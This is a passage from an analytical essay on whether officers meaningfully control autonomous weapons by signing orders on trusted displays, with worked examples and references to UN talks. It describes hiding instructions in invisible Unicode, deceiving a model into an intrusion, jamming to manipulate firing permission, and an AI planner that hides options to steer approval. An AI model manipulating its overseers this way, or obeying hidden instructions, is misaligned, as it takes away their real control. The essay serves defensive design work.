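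Most of the remaining lines reflect the international debate on autonomous weapons. A UN group of government experts has spent years on possible rules. Its draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), proposes limits on the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements a system can undertake on its own. Under the draft, a system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a human, and people should be able to deactivate it in time or it should be able to disable itself. The draft also proposes "understandable human-machine interfaces" but does not specify what they should show.

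The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari examines the report's definition of these systems, which covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can find, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by the operator. The battery would probably qualify even though its order names only drones, because a launcher that can hit a drone can also hit a crewed helicopter.

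Sari also points out that in a networked force, the sensor that finds a target and the computer that confirms it may change from moment to moment. This is a problem for the UNIT line, which names four launchers but not the radar that locates their targets. The signed record should name the radar too, or at least limit which sensors the launchers may use.

The experts' text kept changing until the last days. On 3 September the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that one of the measures on human control essentially followed the group's 2023 report, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* says the 2023 report called for limits on target types and on the duration and scope of operations, so such limits probably survived. Austria complained a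 week later that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch also found, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

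On 21 November governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave the experts two years to draft them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding. For now, an army that put these limits on a display would do so by choice.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes stricter limits on targets in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It would ban autonomous weapons that react to the presence of people or whose target profile represents a person. It would also restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers but may be carrying ordinary passengers again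 by the time a weapon strikes it.

This is why the order's target line reads MILITARY DRONES and refers to a list. The same shop-bought quadcopter might be used to direct artillery fire or to photograph a wedding. Under the ICRC's rule, List 4 could contain only models built for military use, and a person would have to approve every shot at a converted commercial drone. That would make mistakes near the hospital less likely, but it could leave the depot badly exposed if the enemy sent dozens of converted drones at once.

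### What each line depends on

A trusted display can show all twelve lines correctly even when something one of them depends on is wrong. For each line, the table lists what else has to be right and what could make the battery obey that line.

| Field | What the display shows | What else must be right | What could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Name and post, from the signing key's certificate | The register linking keys to people | The launcher's signature check and its list of who may order what |
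| Unit | The battery and every launcher in it | The register linking launcher numbers to machines | Each launcher's check of the order against its own identity |
| Task | One verb from a fixed list, and whether the unit may fire without asking | A shared definition of the verb | A lock on the firing circuit that opens only for this task |
| Target class | The class, the list and the number of types on it | The list, the sensors and the software that identifies aircraft | A separate checker, but only as far as the identification is correct |
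| Area | Centre, radius and ceiling in figures, with a map beside them | The map data and the launcher's position | A geofence outside the AI software |
| Time window | Date, start and end in UTC | The launcher's clock | A timer |
| Maximum engagements | The total, and what counts as one | The counters and the link between launchers | A counter in each launcher |
| Protected objects | Each place and class in full | The register of hospitals, and the signals that identify medical drones | Exclusion zones for places, identification software for aircraft |
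| Stop conditions | Each condition in words | The radio link and the clock | A timer and a switch that cut power to the firing circuit |
| Software version | Product name, version and approval date | The record of approved versions | A chip that measures the software at start-up |
| Sequence number | This order's number and the one it replaces | The launcher's memory | Refusal of any number that is not higher than the last |
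| Expiry | The latest time for loading the order | The launcher's clock | Refusal of late orders |

Simple mechanisms can enforce most of these lines. A timer can close the time window at noon no matter what the AI software concludes. But no timer or counter can enforce the limit to MILITARY DRONES, because the software has to decide what each radar track is. A separate checker can block fire on an aircraft that the software labels a helicopter, but it will allow fire on a helicopter that the software labels a drone. The two limits look equally firm on the screen. A better display would mark the time window "ENFORCED" and the target class "AI DECIDES", provided that independent testers had established which label applied to each limit.

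The area line is somewhere in between. Checking a geofence takes only a simple calculation, but it depends on the launcher's position. If an enemy falsifies satellite navigation signals and shifts a launcher's calculated position by 2 km, the permitted circle and the protected zone around the hospital also shift by 2 km. Surveyors can measure the position of a launcher that stays in one place, but an interceptor in flight still has to calculate its own position.

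Figures also make it hard to see how large an area is. If malware changed the radius from 4 km to 9 km, only one digit on the screen would change, but the area would grow from about 50 to 254 square kilometres. A map would make the difference obvious, but the colonel would then have to trust the map data too. A circle drawn from the signed coordinates could be exactly right while the hospital symbol was in the wrong place or missing, as the Chinese embassy was missing from the maps used to plan the Belgrade bombing. The device should accept only maps signed by a mapping agency, display the edition date, and keep the figures next to the map.

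The limit of eight interceptors looks simpler than it is. If each of the four launchers receives the order and counts its own shots, the battery can fire

4 × 8 = 32

interceptors before every counter reaches its limit. A shared counter would prevent this as long as the launchers could communicate. Without a reliable link, the order could give each launcher two shots, but then a launcher facing the main attack might run out while the others still had six between them.

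*From Evidence to Effect* (2026) describes a related precaution for AI agents whose actions have lasting effects. The system that carries out an action checks the agent's current authority and records the action in one indivisible step, and allows at most one action per key. If the order gave the battery eight such keys, a repeated or delayed message could not make a launcher fire twice on the same key.

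All of this depends on the launchers enforcing the limits. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), a design for authorising AI agents, lists as its first assumption that the system executing an approval must enforce the approval's limits on action, resource and time. If the limits are only instructions to the AI software, the launchers could still exceed what the colonel signed.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher who writes for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that the check must be outside the AI model because an enemy can get a model to ignore its own restraints. Oktenli's example is a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers got a model to carry out most of an intrusion against about thirty organisations by telling it that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. A timer in a launcher does not read messages, so an enemy cannot use them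 to make it act as if noon had not arrived. Oktenli also proposes that a system pause before any high-stakes action and abort if authorisation does not arrive in time.

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University would go further and translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights that shape every decision the software makes. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they argue that a human who approves each strike comes in too late, because algorithms have already positioned the forces and ranked the targets.

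The colonel's order partly follows this advice, since it sets limits before the battery selects anything. But weights are hard to approve on a display, because a colonel can picture a 4 km circle but not what the battery would do with a weight of 0.7 on "avoid the hospital". A weight also makes an action less likely without ruling it out. The limits in a signed order should therefore be hard bounds, although weights might still help the battery choose among the actions those bounds allow.

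### A typed order, a plan and a sentence

The order above is a typed order, meaning that each field accepts only one kind of value, such as a time or a distance. It is short and exact, but a fixed list of fields handles exceptions poorly. If the colonel wants the battery to hold fire while a convoy passes, and the format has no field for that, the colonel must either shrink the area or leave the exception out.

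A reference to a longer plan avoids this restriction. The display might show EXECUTE PLAN 12, REVISION 3, followed by the plan's hash. The hash ties the order to the plan's exact wording but doesn't show the colonel any of it, so the colonel has to rely on whoever read the plan earlier, as the president does with prepared nuclear options.

The length of a plan makes this more than a matter of diligence. Adults typically read English silently at about 240 words a minute. An order of 150 words, which leaves room for a few more exceptions than the colonel's, would take

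150 ÷ 240 = 0.625 minutes

or about 38 seconds. A plan of 300 pages with 400 words each would take

300 × 400 ÷ 240 = 500 minutes

or eight hours and twenty minutes without a break. By then the six-hour window would have closed.

The device could display a summary of the plan, but the summary could leave out actions the plan allows. Suppose it displays "Intercept drones within 4 km of the depot until noon", while page 212 of the plan also allows the battery to attack drone launch sites 30 km away. If the signature covers only the plan, the colonel has approved those attacks without seeing them on the screen. Whoever writes the summary then has the same power over what the signer sees as the author of a clear-signing descriptor.

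Signing the summary along with the plan is an improvement, because it preserves evidence of what the colonel read. But the battery could still follow page 212. The summary restores "what you see is what you sign" only if it also binds the battery, so that the launchers allow an action a only when

summary allows a and plan allows a

Under this rule the launchers would refuse to attack the launch sites, because the summary doesn't permit it. The colonel can approve the order without reading page 212, since nothing there can extend what the summary permits.

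Under this rule, a summary can safely omit restrictions, because the battery must still follow those in the plan, but it must state every permission. If page 90 forbids firing over the harbour, the battery won't do so even if the colonel never saw that page. But a summary written too narrowly could stop the battery from doing something the plan requires, such as protecting a ship just outside the circle. Launchers can check the summary only if it is exact enough for a machine to interpret, so in practice it would be a typed order with a plan attached.

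List 4 is a small version of the same problem. The colonel sees only the list's number and how many types it contains, so the signature should cover the list's hash. The device should also let the colonel open the list and read its six names, which takes only a few seconds.

The third way is to sign a sentence in plain language and have a language model carry it out:

*Until noon, shoot down enemy drones near the depot, but leave anything that might be a medical flight alone.*

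Here the colonel and the machine read exactly the same text, which appears to satisfy the principle fully. A sentence can also express exceptions that no designer anticipated. But somebody still has to decide what "near" means. If the colonel means 2 km and the model uses 10 km, the model's circle covers 25 times the area. "Noon" might be local time or UTC, and "might be" could cover almost any small drone.

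The limits that actually govern the battery are

L = M(t, c, v)

where t is the signed sentence, c is everything else the model has read, such as maps, earlier messages and sensor reports, and v is the model's version. The colonel has seen and signed only t. The same sentence can therefore produce different limits after a software update, or after an enemy has managed to place a misleading message among the reports. Adding c and v to the signed data would allow investigators to reconstruct what happened, but the colonel would still not have seen L.

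### Characters that do not appear

Plain language also brings back an old danger, because a sentence can contain characters that the colonel cannot see. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes invisible counterparts of the English letters and digits. An attacker could use them to add "ignore the hospital" to the end of the order. Most screens would not show the added words, but a language model might read them and act on them.

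Other characters are invisible but change what the colonel sees. One makes the text after it run from right to left. If an order stores a limit as this character followed by 21, the screen shows 12, while a program that ignores the character reads 21. The colonel also can't tell the Cyrillic letter С from the Latin C in most fonts, but a computer treats them as different letters, so an attacker who had registered a unit under the Cyrillic name could redirect an order for BATTERY C.

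The safest defence is a short list of permitted characters. For English orders, 26 capital letters, ten digits, the space and a few punctuation marks are enough. The signing device and the launchers should refuse an order that contains anything else. The device should not delete the unwanted characters for display and then sign the original, because the screen and the signed bytes would again differ. It should also refuse long runs of spaces, which could push part of an order off the screen, and use a font in which O and 0 look clearly different.

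An alliance whose members use several alphabets would need a character list for each one and a rule against mixing alphabets within a name. The lists would guarantee that the colonel sees every character in an order, but the distance meant by a word like "near" could still be unclear.

### What a read-back adds

In air traffic control, pilots repeat instructions so that the controller can tell whether they heard them correctly. A machine could also read back an order given in plain language. But if it answers "Understood, I will shoot down enemy drones near the depot until noon", the colonel learns only that it received the words. A useful read-back is more exact than the order. If the machine turns the sentence into the twelve fields and displays AREA: 10 KM, the colonel can see that it misunderstood "near" and correct it.

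The colonel should then sign the fields instead of the sentence, and the launchers should enforce those fields. Otherwise the read-back is a summary with no binding force, and the model could display 4 km but act on 10 km. With a signed read-back, the language model helps draft the order but doesn't determine what the order permits. Chepuri and Srivastava's hospital robot works similarly, keeping the spoken request only as an explanation.

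The battery could send a second read-back after it receives the signed order. Each launcher would decode the order with its own map, list and register of units and reply, for example:

ORDER 417 LOADED. 4 LAUNCHERS READY. LIST 4 HAS 6 TYPES. AREA INCLUDES 1 HOSPITAL AND 2 VILLAGES.

A colonel who did not know about the villages could learn of them from the reply, which could also reveal an outdated map or a missing launcher. The launchers would have to sign the reply, and the colonel's trusted display would have to show it, because a compromised laptop could invent a reassuring answer. In this example the order must load by 0545, which leaves at least fifteen minutes for the exchange before the battery may fire. But a reply by radio may give away the battery's position. The reply also cannot expose an error in a map that the device and the launchers both use, such as a wrong location for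 the hospital.

Some officers already want a spoken version for AI recommendations. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a scenario in which a commander has 90 seconds to decide on a strike that an ally's AI system has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The article proposes a call-and-response in which the operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identifier and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each by name before authorising the strike.

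This makes it harder to approve a strike without noticing where the recommendation came from, although repeating four items can become a habit. It also takes time. At 150 words a minute, reading a 150-word order aloud takes a minute, which would leave the commander 30 seconds to think. The colonel has more time, because an order that sets limits in advance can wait until its readers have finished.

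### Permission that can lapse

The colonel signs before six, but much can change by noon. The order already covers some changes. For example, the battery must stop after 60 seconds without contact. But the order has no rule for what happens when contact returns.

Oktenli (2026) takes up this question in another article for the Modern War Institute. Oktenli describes an autonomous weapon as having a "permission state", the set of actions its software may take without fresh human input, which an enemy can attack as well as the sensors. Suppose jamming ruins a battery's radar picture and the battery correctly loses permission to fire. If permission returns with the first clean reading, an enemy who controls the jammer can influence when the battery may fire. Oktenli's rule is to withdraw permission immediately but restore it slowly, after good evidence has lasted for some time, independent sensors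 agree, an operator has confirmed, or some combination of these.

Suppose a jammer disrupts the radar for 5 seconds in every 20. If the battery regains permission to fire as soon as the data is clean, it has permission 75% of the time, and loses and regains it three times a minute. If it must first have 30 seconds of clean data, it never regains permission, because each clean interval lasts only 15 seconds.

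That prevents the enemy from switching the battery's permission on and off, but it also lets a jammer that operates a quarter of the time silence the battery completely. Oktenli considers the objection that an enemy could jam continuously and so create a safe area. The reply is that a weapon should lose only the permissions that depend on the lost evidence. It could go on tracking targets and moving, and it might still engage some types of target if several independent sensors on board confirmed them. This seems right as far as it goes, but it is less convincing for a battery that relies on one radar. And since Oktenli notes that intermittent jamming can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate, slow recovery may make a safe area cheaper for the enemy to create. The length of the delay is therefore a military judgement, and the colonel should see it. The order needs another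 line:

RESUME: AFTER 30 S OF CLEAN DATA FROM 2 SENSORS, OR BY NEW ORDER

Oktenli also wants to tie each permission to the evidence that justified it. If the sensor data, the model version, the navigation solution, the target track or the policy changes before the weapon fires, the permission should no longer count. No officer could approve this evidence directly, because radar data can change every second, so the colonel can only sign the rules, and a checker in the battery has to apply them to each shot.

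For example, at 09:14:03 the checker might permit one shot at track 88, based on that second's radar data and SENTRY 5.2. If number 88 passes to another aircraft before the launch, as a track number did near the *Vincennes*, the permission lapses and the checker must start again. An interruption should have the same effect. *From Evidence to Effect* keeps a count that shows whether permission has lasted without a break or was withdrawn and later restored. With this count, a shot approved before a stop signal could not go ahead after the battery resumed.

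*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a prototype built on a similar idea. The prototype numbers each state of an agent's authority as an "epoch", so that it can reject an action authorised in an earlier one. The test scenarios include replacing the AI model after approval and making a trivial change that should not affect permission, since a system that withdrew permission after every such change would be useless. The speed tests covered only calculations on one computer, excluding network delays and the model's running time, so they give little idea of how the method would perform in a battery under attack.

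The SOFTWARE line applies the same principle over hours instead of seconds. It ensures that the battery runs the version that testers approved, although the colonel cannot tell from "SENTRY 5.2" how that version behaves. The signature should cover a hash of everything that affects the software's decisions, including the AI model, its settings and List 4. The device should compare the full hash with its record of approved versions before it displays the name. Showing only the first eight characters of the hash would not be enough, because an attacker could produce a malicious version with the same eight characters after about four billion attempts, which is easy for a computer.

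If engineers install an urgent security fix at nine o'clock, the software no longer matches the order, and the battery stops until the colonel signs a new one. The fix itself may also need review. The article on The Cove reports that lawyers are debating whether a military AI system needs a new legal review whenever its model is updated, retrained or replaced, and it suggests flagging recommendations from recently updated models. A system that kept learning while it operated would be even harder to approve, because it could change from the approved version without anyone installing an update. For an order like the colonel's, the simplest rule is to switch learning off until the window closes.

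## Whether approval on such a display is meaningful

With learning switched off and every limit on one screen, the colonel's order is close to the best case for a trusted display. It is less clear what the colonel has decided by signing it. The argument that the signature is a real decision has four premises:

1. What the display shows is what the approver signs.
2. The approver can understand it in the time available.
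3. What the display shows bounds what the force may do.
4. The approver can judge whether the facts behind the order are right.

If all four hold, approval is a decision about what the force will do.

Small orders meet these premises more easily than large ones. Suppose a general on the same invented island has to approve a 30-day campaign to reopen a blockaded port. AI software drafted the plan, which uses 3,000 autonomous aircraft, vehicles and boats.

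Good hardware can nearly guarantee that the colonel signs what the display shows. The colonel cannot see inside the device, but the army can inspect samples and hand devices out at random. The display helps the general less, because a campaign plan doesn't fit on a screen and the display can show only a summary and a hash.

### A perfect display of an unreadable plan

Suppose engineers give the general a screen that shows the entire plan without error. The plan consists of two million rules, each in plain English, such as "If boat 212 loses contact north of the breakwater and fewer than three aircraft are overhead, withdraw." At five seconds a rule, reading them would take

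2,000,000 × 5 = 10,000,000 seconds

or about 116 days without a break, nearly four times the length of the campaign. The general would sign exactly what the display showed and still have little idea what the force would do.

A general's staff could divide the reading and still miss a danger that comes from how the rules combine. Fifty officers could read the plan in about seven working days, but each would know only 40,000 of the rules.

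*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets a condition called tracing, which also applies here. At least one person who designs or uses a system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may hold them responsible for it. The paper describes a case in which nobody meets this condition, because the programmers know the system's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the system. The same could easily happen if fifty officers each know a fiftieth of the plan and a general answers for all of it.

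A better reply is that the general can learn how the force behaves without learning its rules. The staff could simulate the campaign a thousand times and show the general the results. Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the tracing condition leaves open how much a person must understand. Knowing how a system typically behaves might be enough, or the person might need expert knowledge of its inner logic. Knowing typical behaviour seems a fair standard for the colonel, who knows the battery from its trials and has never read its source code.

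But trials are a good guide only to similar conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Testers can fly six types of drone over a depot in many kinds of weather. They can't test a month of fighting against an enemy who adapts as thoroughly, so the general would learn much less from the simulations.

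Even the colonel needs to know more than the screen shows. Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, lists what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Of these, the display covers only the stop conditions. Half a minute with the order is enough only if the colonel has already learned the rest. The experiments on voters and wallet users also suggest that some officers won't read even a short order.

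### An honest order to "secure the province"

Suppose the general signs an order that reads only SECURE THE PROVINCE. The screen shows the whole order, and the general understands the words immediately. But the order does not limit how the force may carry it out, so the force could obey with 40 checkpoints and a few patrols, or with a curfew and artillery.

Commanders have always given such orders, which is the best defence of them. A general tells a brigade commander what to achieve and leaves the method open, and people still regard the general as in command. A good AI system might interpret the order as sensibly as many brigade commanders would, so skill may not be the main difference. But a brigade commander can refuse an unlawful order and stand trial for a crime. The December 2025 draft by the UN expert group on autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) affirms that nobody can transfer responsibility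 to machines. Errors also differ in scale, because two hundred captains would misread the general in different ways, and some would call to ask, but if one AI model interprets the order for every unit, a single misreading affects the whole province at once.

A sensible interpreter would still have to make choices that the general never considered. Say a militia holds the town hall. The force could storm it, which would probably kill 20 people and end the fighting in a day, or surround it for three weeks while the town runs short of food. Reasonable people might find that neither option is clearly better. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and argues that it creates a problem for tracking, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's other condition, which requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Software could meet that condition whether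 it stormed the hall or surrounded it. If an inquiry later asked why the force had stormed the hall, the general could not give a reason, because the general had not made that choice.

Hard limits would help. The order could add NO WEAPON HEAVIER THAN A RIFLE, NO ENTRY TO THE OLD TOWN and ENDS 14 DEC, enforced by locks, a geofence and a timer. The general would then have decided what the force may not do, but the software would still choose between storming and waiting.

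Some published examples of orders specify only part of what the system will do. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* suggests that in an intense war, where no civilians are present, a commander might authorise a system to "identify and destroy targets" in a defined area. A geofence could enforce the area, but the software would decide what counted as a target.

The colonel's limits leave the battery far fewer choices. It can do little except fire at a drone inside the 4 km circle or hold its fire. Even here, the premise holds fully only for the limits that the display could mark ENFORCED, and the target class is not one of them.

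### An order right when signed and wrong an hour later

The approver also has to judge whether the facts behind an order are right, and a careful officer can be correct by luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe someone watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final. While the viewer makes coffee, rain stops the match and the broadcaster switches to the previous year's final between the same players. The viewer comes back, sees Federer about to win, and turns off the television. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief that Federer won is true and reasonable, but the viewer would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

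Drawing on the philosopher Robert Nozick, they require a person's beliefs to track the facts, meaning the beliefs would have been different if the facts had been. This gives an approver a useful test: if this were false, would my screen look different? For the hospital in the colonel's order, the answer is yes only if somebody updates the register when a hospital moves. In Belgrade in 1999, the answer would have been no. For a similar purpose, The Cove suggests that a legal officer ask before a strike, among other questions, whether the available evidence would identify the target as lawful without the AI's recommendation.

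No commander can check everything, and the law does not expect it. The practical question is how many facts an order relies on. If each is 99% likely to be right, independently of the others, an order that relies on five facts has a

0.99⁵ ≈ 95%

chance of having them all right. For a campaign that relies on 500, the chance is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

Many of the campaign's errors would be harmless, but the general has no way of knowing which.

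Facts can also change after approval. Suppose the colonel checks everything and signs at 0530. An hour later an aid agency starts flying medicine to a nearby village, using second-hand drones of a model on List 4. The drones don't send the signal that the battery uses to recognise medical drones, and the battery shoots one down. The order was right when the colonel signed it, and the battery stayed within every limit its mechanisms could enforce.

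If there is a 5% chance in any hour that something happens that would have changed the colonel's mind, the chance that it happens during the six-hour window is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

Over the general's 30 days, it is practically certain.

*Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) proposes that an AI agent work out its authority again from current conditions before it acts, and halt unless it can establish all of them. This would not have saved the aid drone, and neither would Oktenli's rule that permission lapses when the evidence for it changes, because nobody had thought to list "no aid flights" among the conditions. A person who heard about the flights could have sent the stop signal, so someone has to keep following events after the colonel signs.

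Another solution would be to renew the approval every hour. The colonel could manage six renewals in a morning, with some risk of approving out of habit, but the general would need 720. The premise can therefore hold for a few hours for a narrow order, but for a campaign it could hold only at the start, if at all.

### True orders from a selective planner

Suppose an AI planner sends the general only short, accurate orders with firm limits, and the general has time to check the facts behind each one. An enemy missile launcher has parked beside a school. The planner finds three options: strike the launcher tonight while the school is empty, jam its radar, or wait until it drives away in the morning and strike it on the road. The general would prefer waiting, then jamming, then striking tonight, and last, doing nothing. The planner submits only the order to strike tonight, and the general signs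 it.

All four premises hold, yet the general would have chosen differently with the full list. If V(x) is how good option x looks to the general, the general will sign x when

V(x) > V(do nothing)

Since the planner chooses x, it can get approval for any order that the general prefers to doing nothing. The general's preferences among the hidden options have no effect.

The general did decide on this one order, since the general could have refused it and knew what the strike would involve. But over a month of such orders, the planner's selection would shape the campaign more than the general's approvals. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that the approver knows the main alternatives.

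Refusing is also a weaker check than it looks. Suppose the general would turn down a certain kind of risky order nine times in ten. If the planner submits 20 versions and the general judges each independently, the chance of at least one approval is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute in June 2026, described a related danger, in which steps that each look harmless add up to decisive harm. A planner could ask to move one company at a time, with a good reason for each move, until a brigade surrounded the parliament. A display that showed only the latest order would not reveal this pattern, so the display should also show the combined effect of all the orders in force.

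None of this requires a hostile planner. Peter Layton, a defence analyst cited in The Cove, argues that AI favours what it can quantify over what it can't, and easier targets over harder ones. Annett and Giordano's complaint in Breaking Defense that human approval comes too late also applies here. They had put more trust in approval eight months earlier, when *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) called for immediate human evaluation and approval whenever a system selected or engaged a target.

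The same problem could affect a decision to go to war. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) expect AI systems to give leaders predictions and recommendations about using force. The leaders would still make the final decision, but people tend to defer to computers. Erskine and Miller worry that people will defer even more if they mistake fluent output for careful deliberation.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a well-known philosophical case in which a captain tells a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, or all of them will die. On one analysis, responsibility traces back to the captain, because he designed the choice. The planner is in the captain's position, but a court cannot try it, so responsibility would have to trace back to the people who built it, configured it or put it between the general and the options.

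Those people could require the planner to record every option it considered and have staff review a random sample of the ones it held back. The general could also get proposals from a second planner by a different developer. A line on the display reading OPTIONS FOUND: 3, SHOWN: 1 would prompt the general to ask about the other two. But the planner would supply those numbers, and the signing device could not check them.

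### Whether control requires understanding

The tracking and tracing conditions come from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if it results from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to people who act through machines. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough for control, because someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little. They don't insist that a person approve each attack, and they partly agree with Roorda, who argues that a commander can keep control by planning an attack properly before launch. But they doubt that following official procedures ensures that the commander understands the weapon.

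The colonel's order could satisfy both conditions if the software reliably recognised medical drones and the colonel was well trained, but the general's campaign probably could not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack also has meaningful control of it. A general who understood every order in a coup would have meaningful control too, so preventing a coup requires a different safeguard, such as approval by several people.

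Governments have not agreed on how much understanding to require. According to The Cove, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, while US policy refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment". WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the US delegation to the UN talks rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and suggested "good faith human judgement and care". An officer who honestly trusted an order without understanding it might meet the American wording but not the tracing condition.

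Delegates to the talks on lethal autonomous weapons argued over small changes of wording because the talks work by consensus. On 1 September, Bonnie Docherty urged them to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control", in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate spoke after the group adopted its report and referred to its wording as "control and human judgment". This suggests that "human" ended up attached only to "judgment". Turkey added that the phrase should not be read as requiring constant direct control. According to another United Nations transcript, Russia accepts that humans must control these weapons but wants each state to choose how.

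The requirement closest to understanding was also in dispute. An early draft asked states to make a weapon's effects predictable and explainable to those responsible for using it. That sentence was later removed, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to the removal in January. By August the draft again required predictability and explainability, according to the ICRC (2026), which connected this to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. The connection makes sense because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot limit the attack to lawful targets. The chair's summary of the final report mentions a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, but does not specify which people or how well they must understand them.

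### Whether enforced limits are enough

Oktenli argues that policies like the American one demand human judgement without providing a mechanism for it. If a weapon acts by default while an officer supervises, it may finish before the officer can intervene. The commander is then responsible for a decision that nobody with authority made. In the June article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli proposes a mechanism outside the AI, with stricter rules when more is at stake. A system might collect data or change position by itself, but a strike near protected civilian buildings would need a person's approval. The mechanism doesn't depend on how the AI works, so the army can limit what the AI does without understanding its internals.

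Michael Carey, who heads an AI association, relies even more on limits set in advance. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Carey argues that the war in Ukraine has ended the requirement for a human to approve every lethal attack. Jamming cuts the link to the operator, and where links survive, targets arrive faster than operators can review them. Carey proposes that commanders divide the battlefield into cells and set, for each cell and period, how much a drone may do alone. A drone entering a cell with a hospital would become more restricted without needing a message from anyone. Each boundary would have an author and an expiry time, so investigators could later ask whether the author had classified the cell correctly.

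A commander can make these decisions at human speed, which is a real advantage over approving strikes in seconds. But the number of cells makes the map slow to check. An area of 20 by 50 km divided into 500-metre squares has 4,000 cells, and checking each one once for five seconds would take more than five and a half hours. With 5 km squares there would be only 40, but one hospital would then restrict drones over 25 square kilometres. Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome maps drafted by machines. That could bring back the selective planner, with the commander approving whichever map the software had drawn.

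Enforcement therefore keeps a weapon within its limits, but choosing those limits well takes understanding. A geofence can keep a battery within 4 km of a depot even if nobody understands its software. Somebody still has to know the ground, and roughly what the battery will do there, to see that 4 km is better than 9. The campaign group Article 36 (2025) includes both informed moral and legal assessments and limits on targets, time and area among its elements of meaningful control. For the colonel's order, each side could probably accept the other's requirement. They would disagree about the general's campaign, where an army could enforce thousands of limits that no single person understood.

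### False assurance

A trusted display could also make matters worse. Carey writes that approval in seconds often amounts to "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". Oktenli similarly complains in *Military AI confidence you cannot see* that human oversight is shrinking to accepting or rejecting a confidence score, while a human remains in charge on paper. A signature from a trusted display would make that paper record especially convincing, because it would prove that the officer had approved the exact text, though not that the officer had read it.

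The magazine +972, relying on six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that approvals took about 20 seconds when Israel used Lavender, a system that helped to identify targets in Gaza. According to The Cove, the Israeli military called the magazine's figures baseless and said such systems assist human analysts without replacing them. Signed records could have settled who approved what, and perhaps how long each approval took, but not whether 20 seconds was enough time to review a target.

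Trust in the display could also weaken other checks. Suppose malware falsifies 1% of an army's orders and another 3% rely on a wrong fact. The army introduces displays that stop the malware completely, but its staff then check facts less carefully and factual errors double. The share of bad orders rises from 4% to 6%.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that accountability gaps come from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices, not from the technology. This seems largely true of displays. An army could record how long each order stayed on the screen, and question an officer who approved a 100-word order in three seconds when reading it takes about 25. Officers might let the time pass without reading, so the army would also need to test them with false orders. The device could also state what the officer is approving: "YOU ARE APPROVING THESE LIMITS. THE SOFTWARE WILL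 CHOOSE THE TARGETS."

### The weaker conclusion

The original conclusion is nearly true for the colonel. A colonel who has good training, time to check the facts and a way to stop the battery decides, by signing the order, most of what the battery may do that morning. The conclusion is false for the general, because the plan is too long to understand, its limits leave too much undecided, and the facts it relies on will change.

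A weaker conclusion holds for both of them if the display shows every enforced limit and the force accepts only orders signed on it. Malware on an ordinary computer then cannot substitute a different order without changing what the approver sees, and the army has a record of who approved which limits.

After the battery shot down the aid drone, for example, investigators could see from that record that at 0530 the colonel had approved List 4, the 4 km circle and the six-hour window. They could rule out a forged or altered order and ask who had known about the aid flights and why nobody had sent the stop signal.
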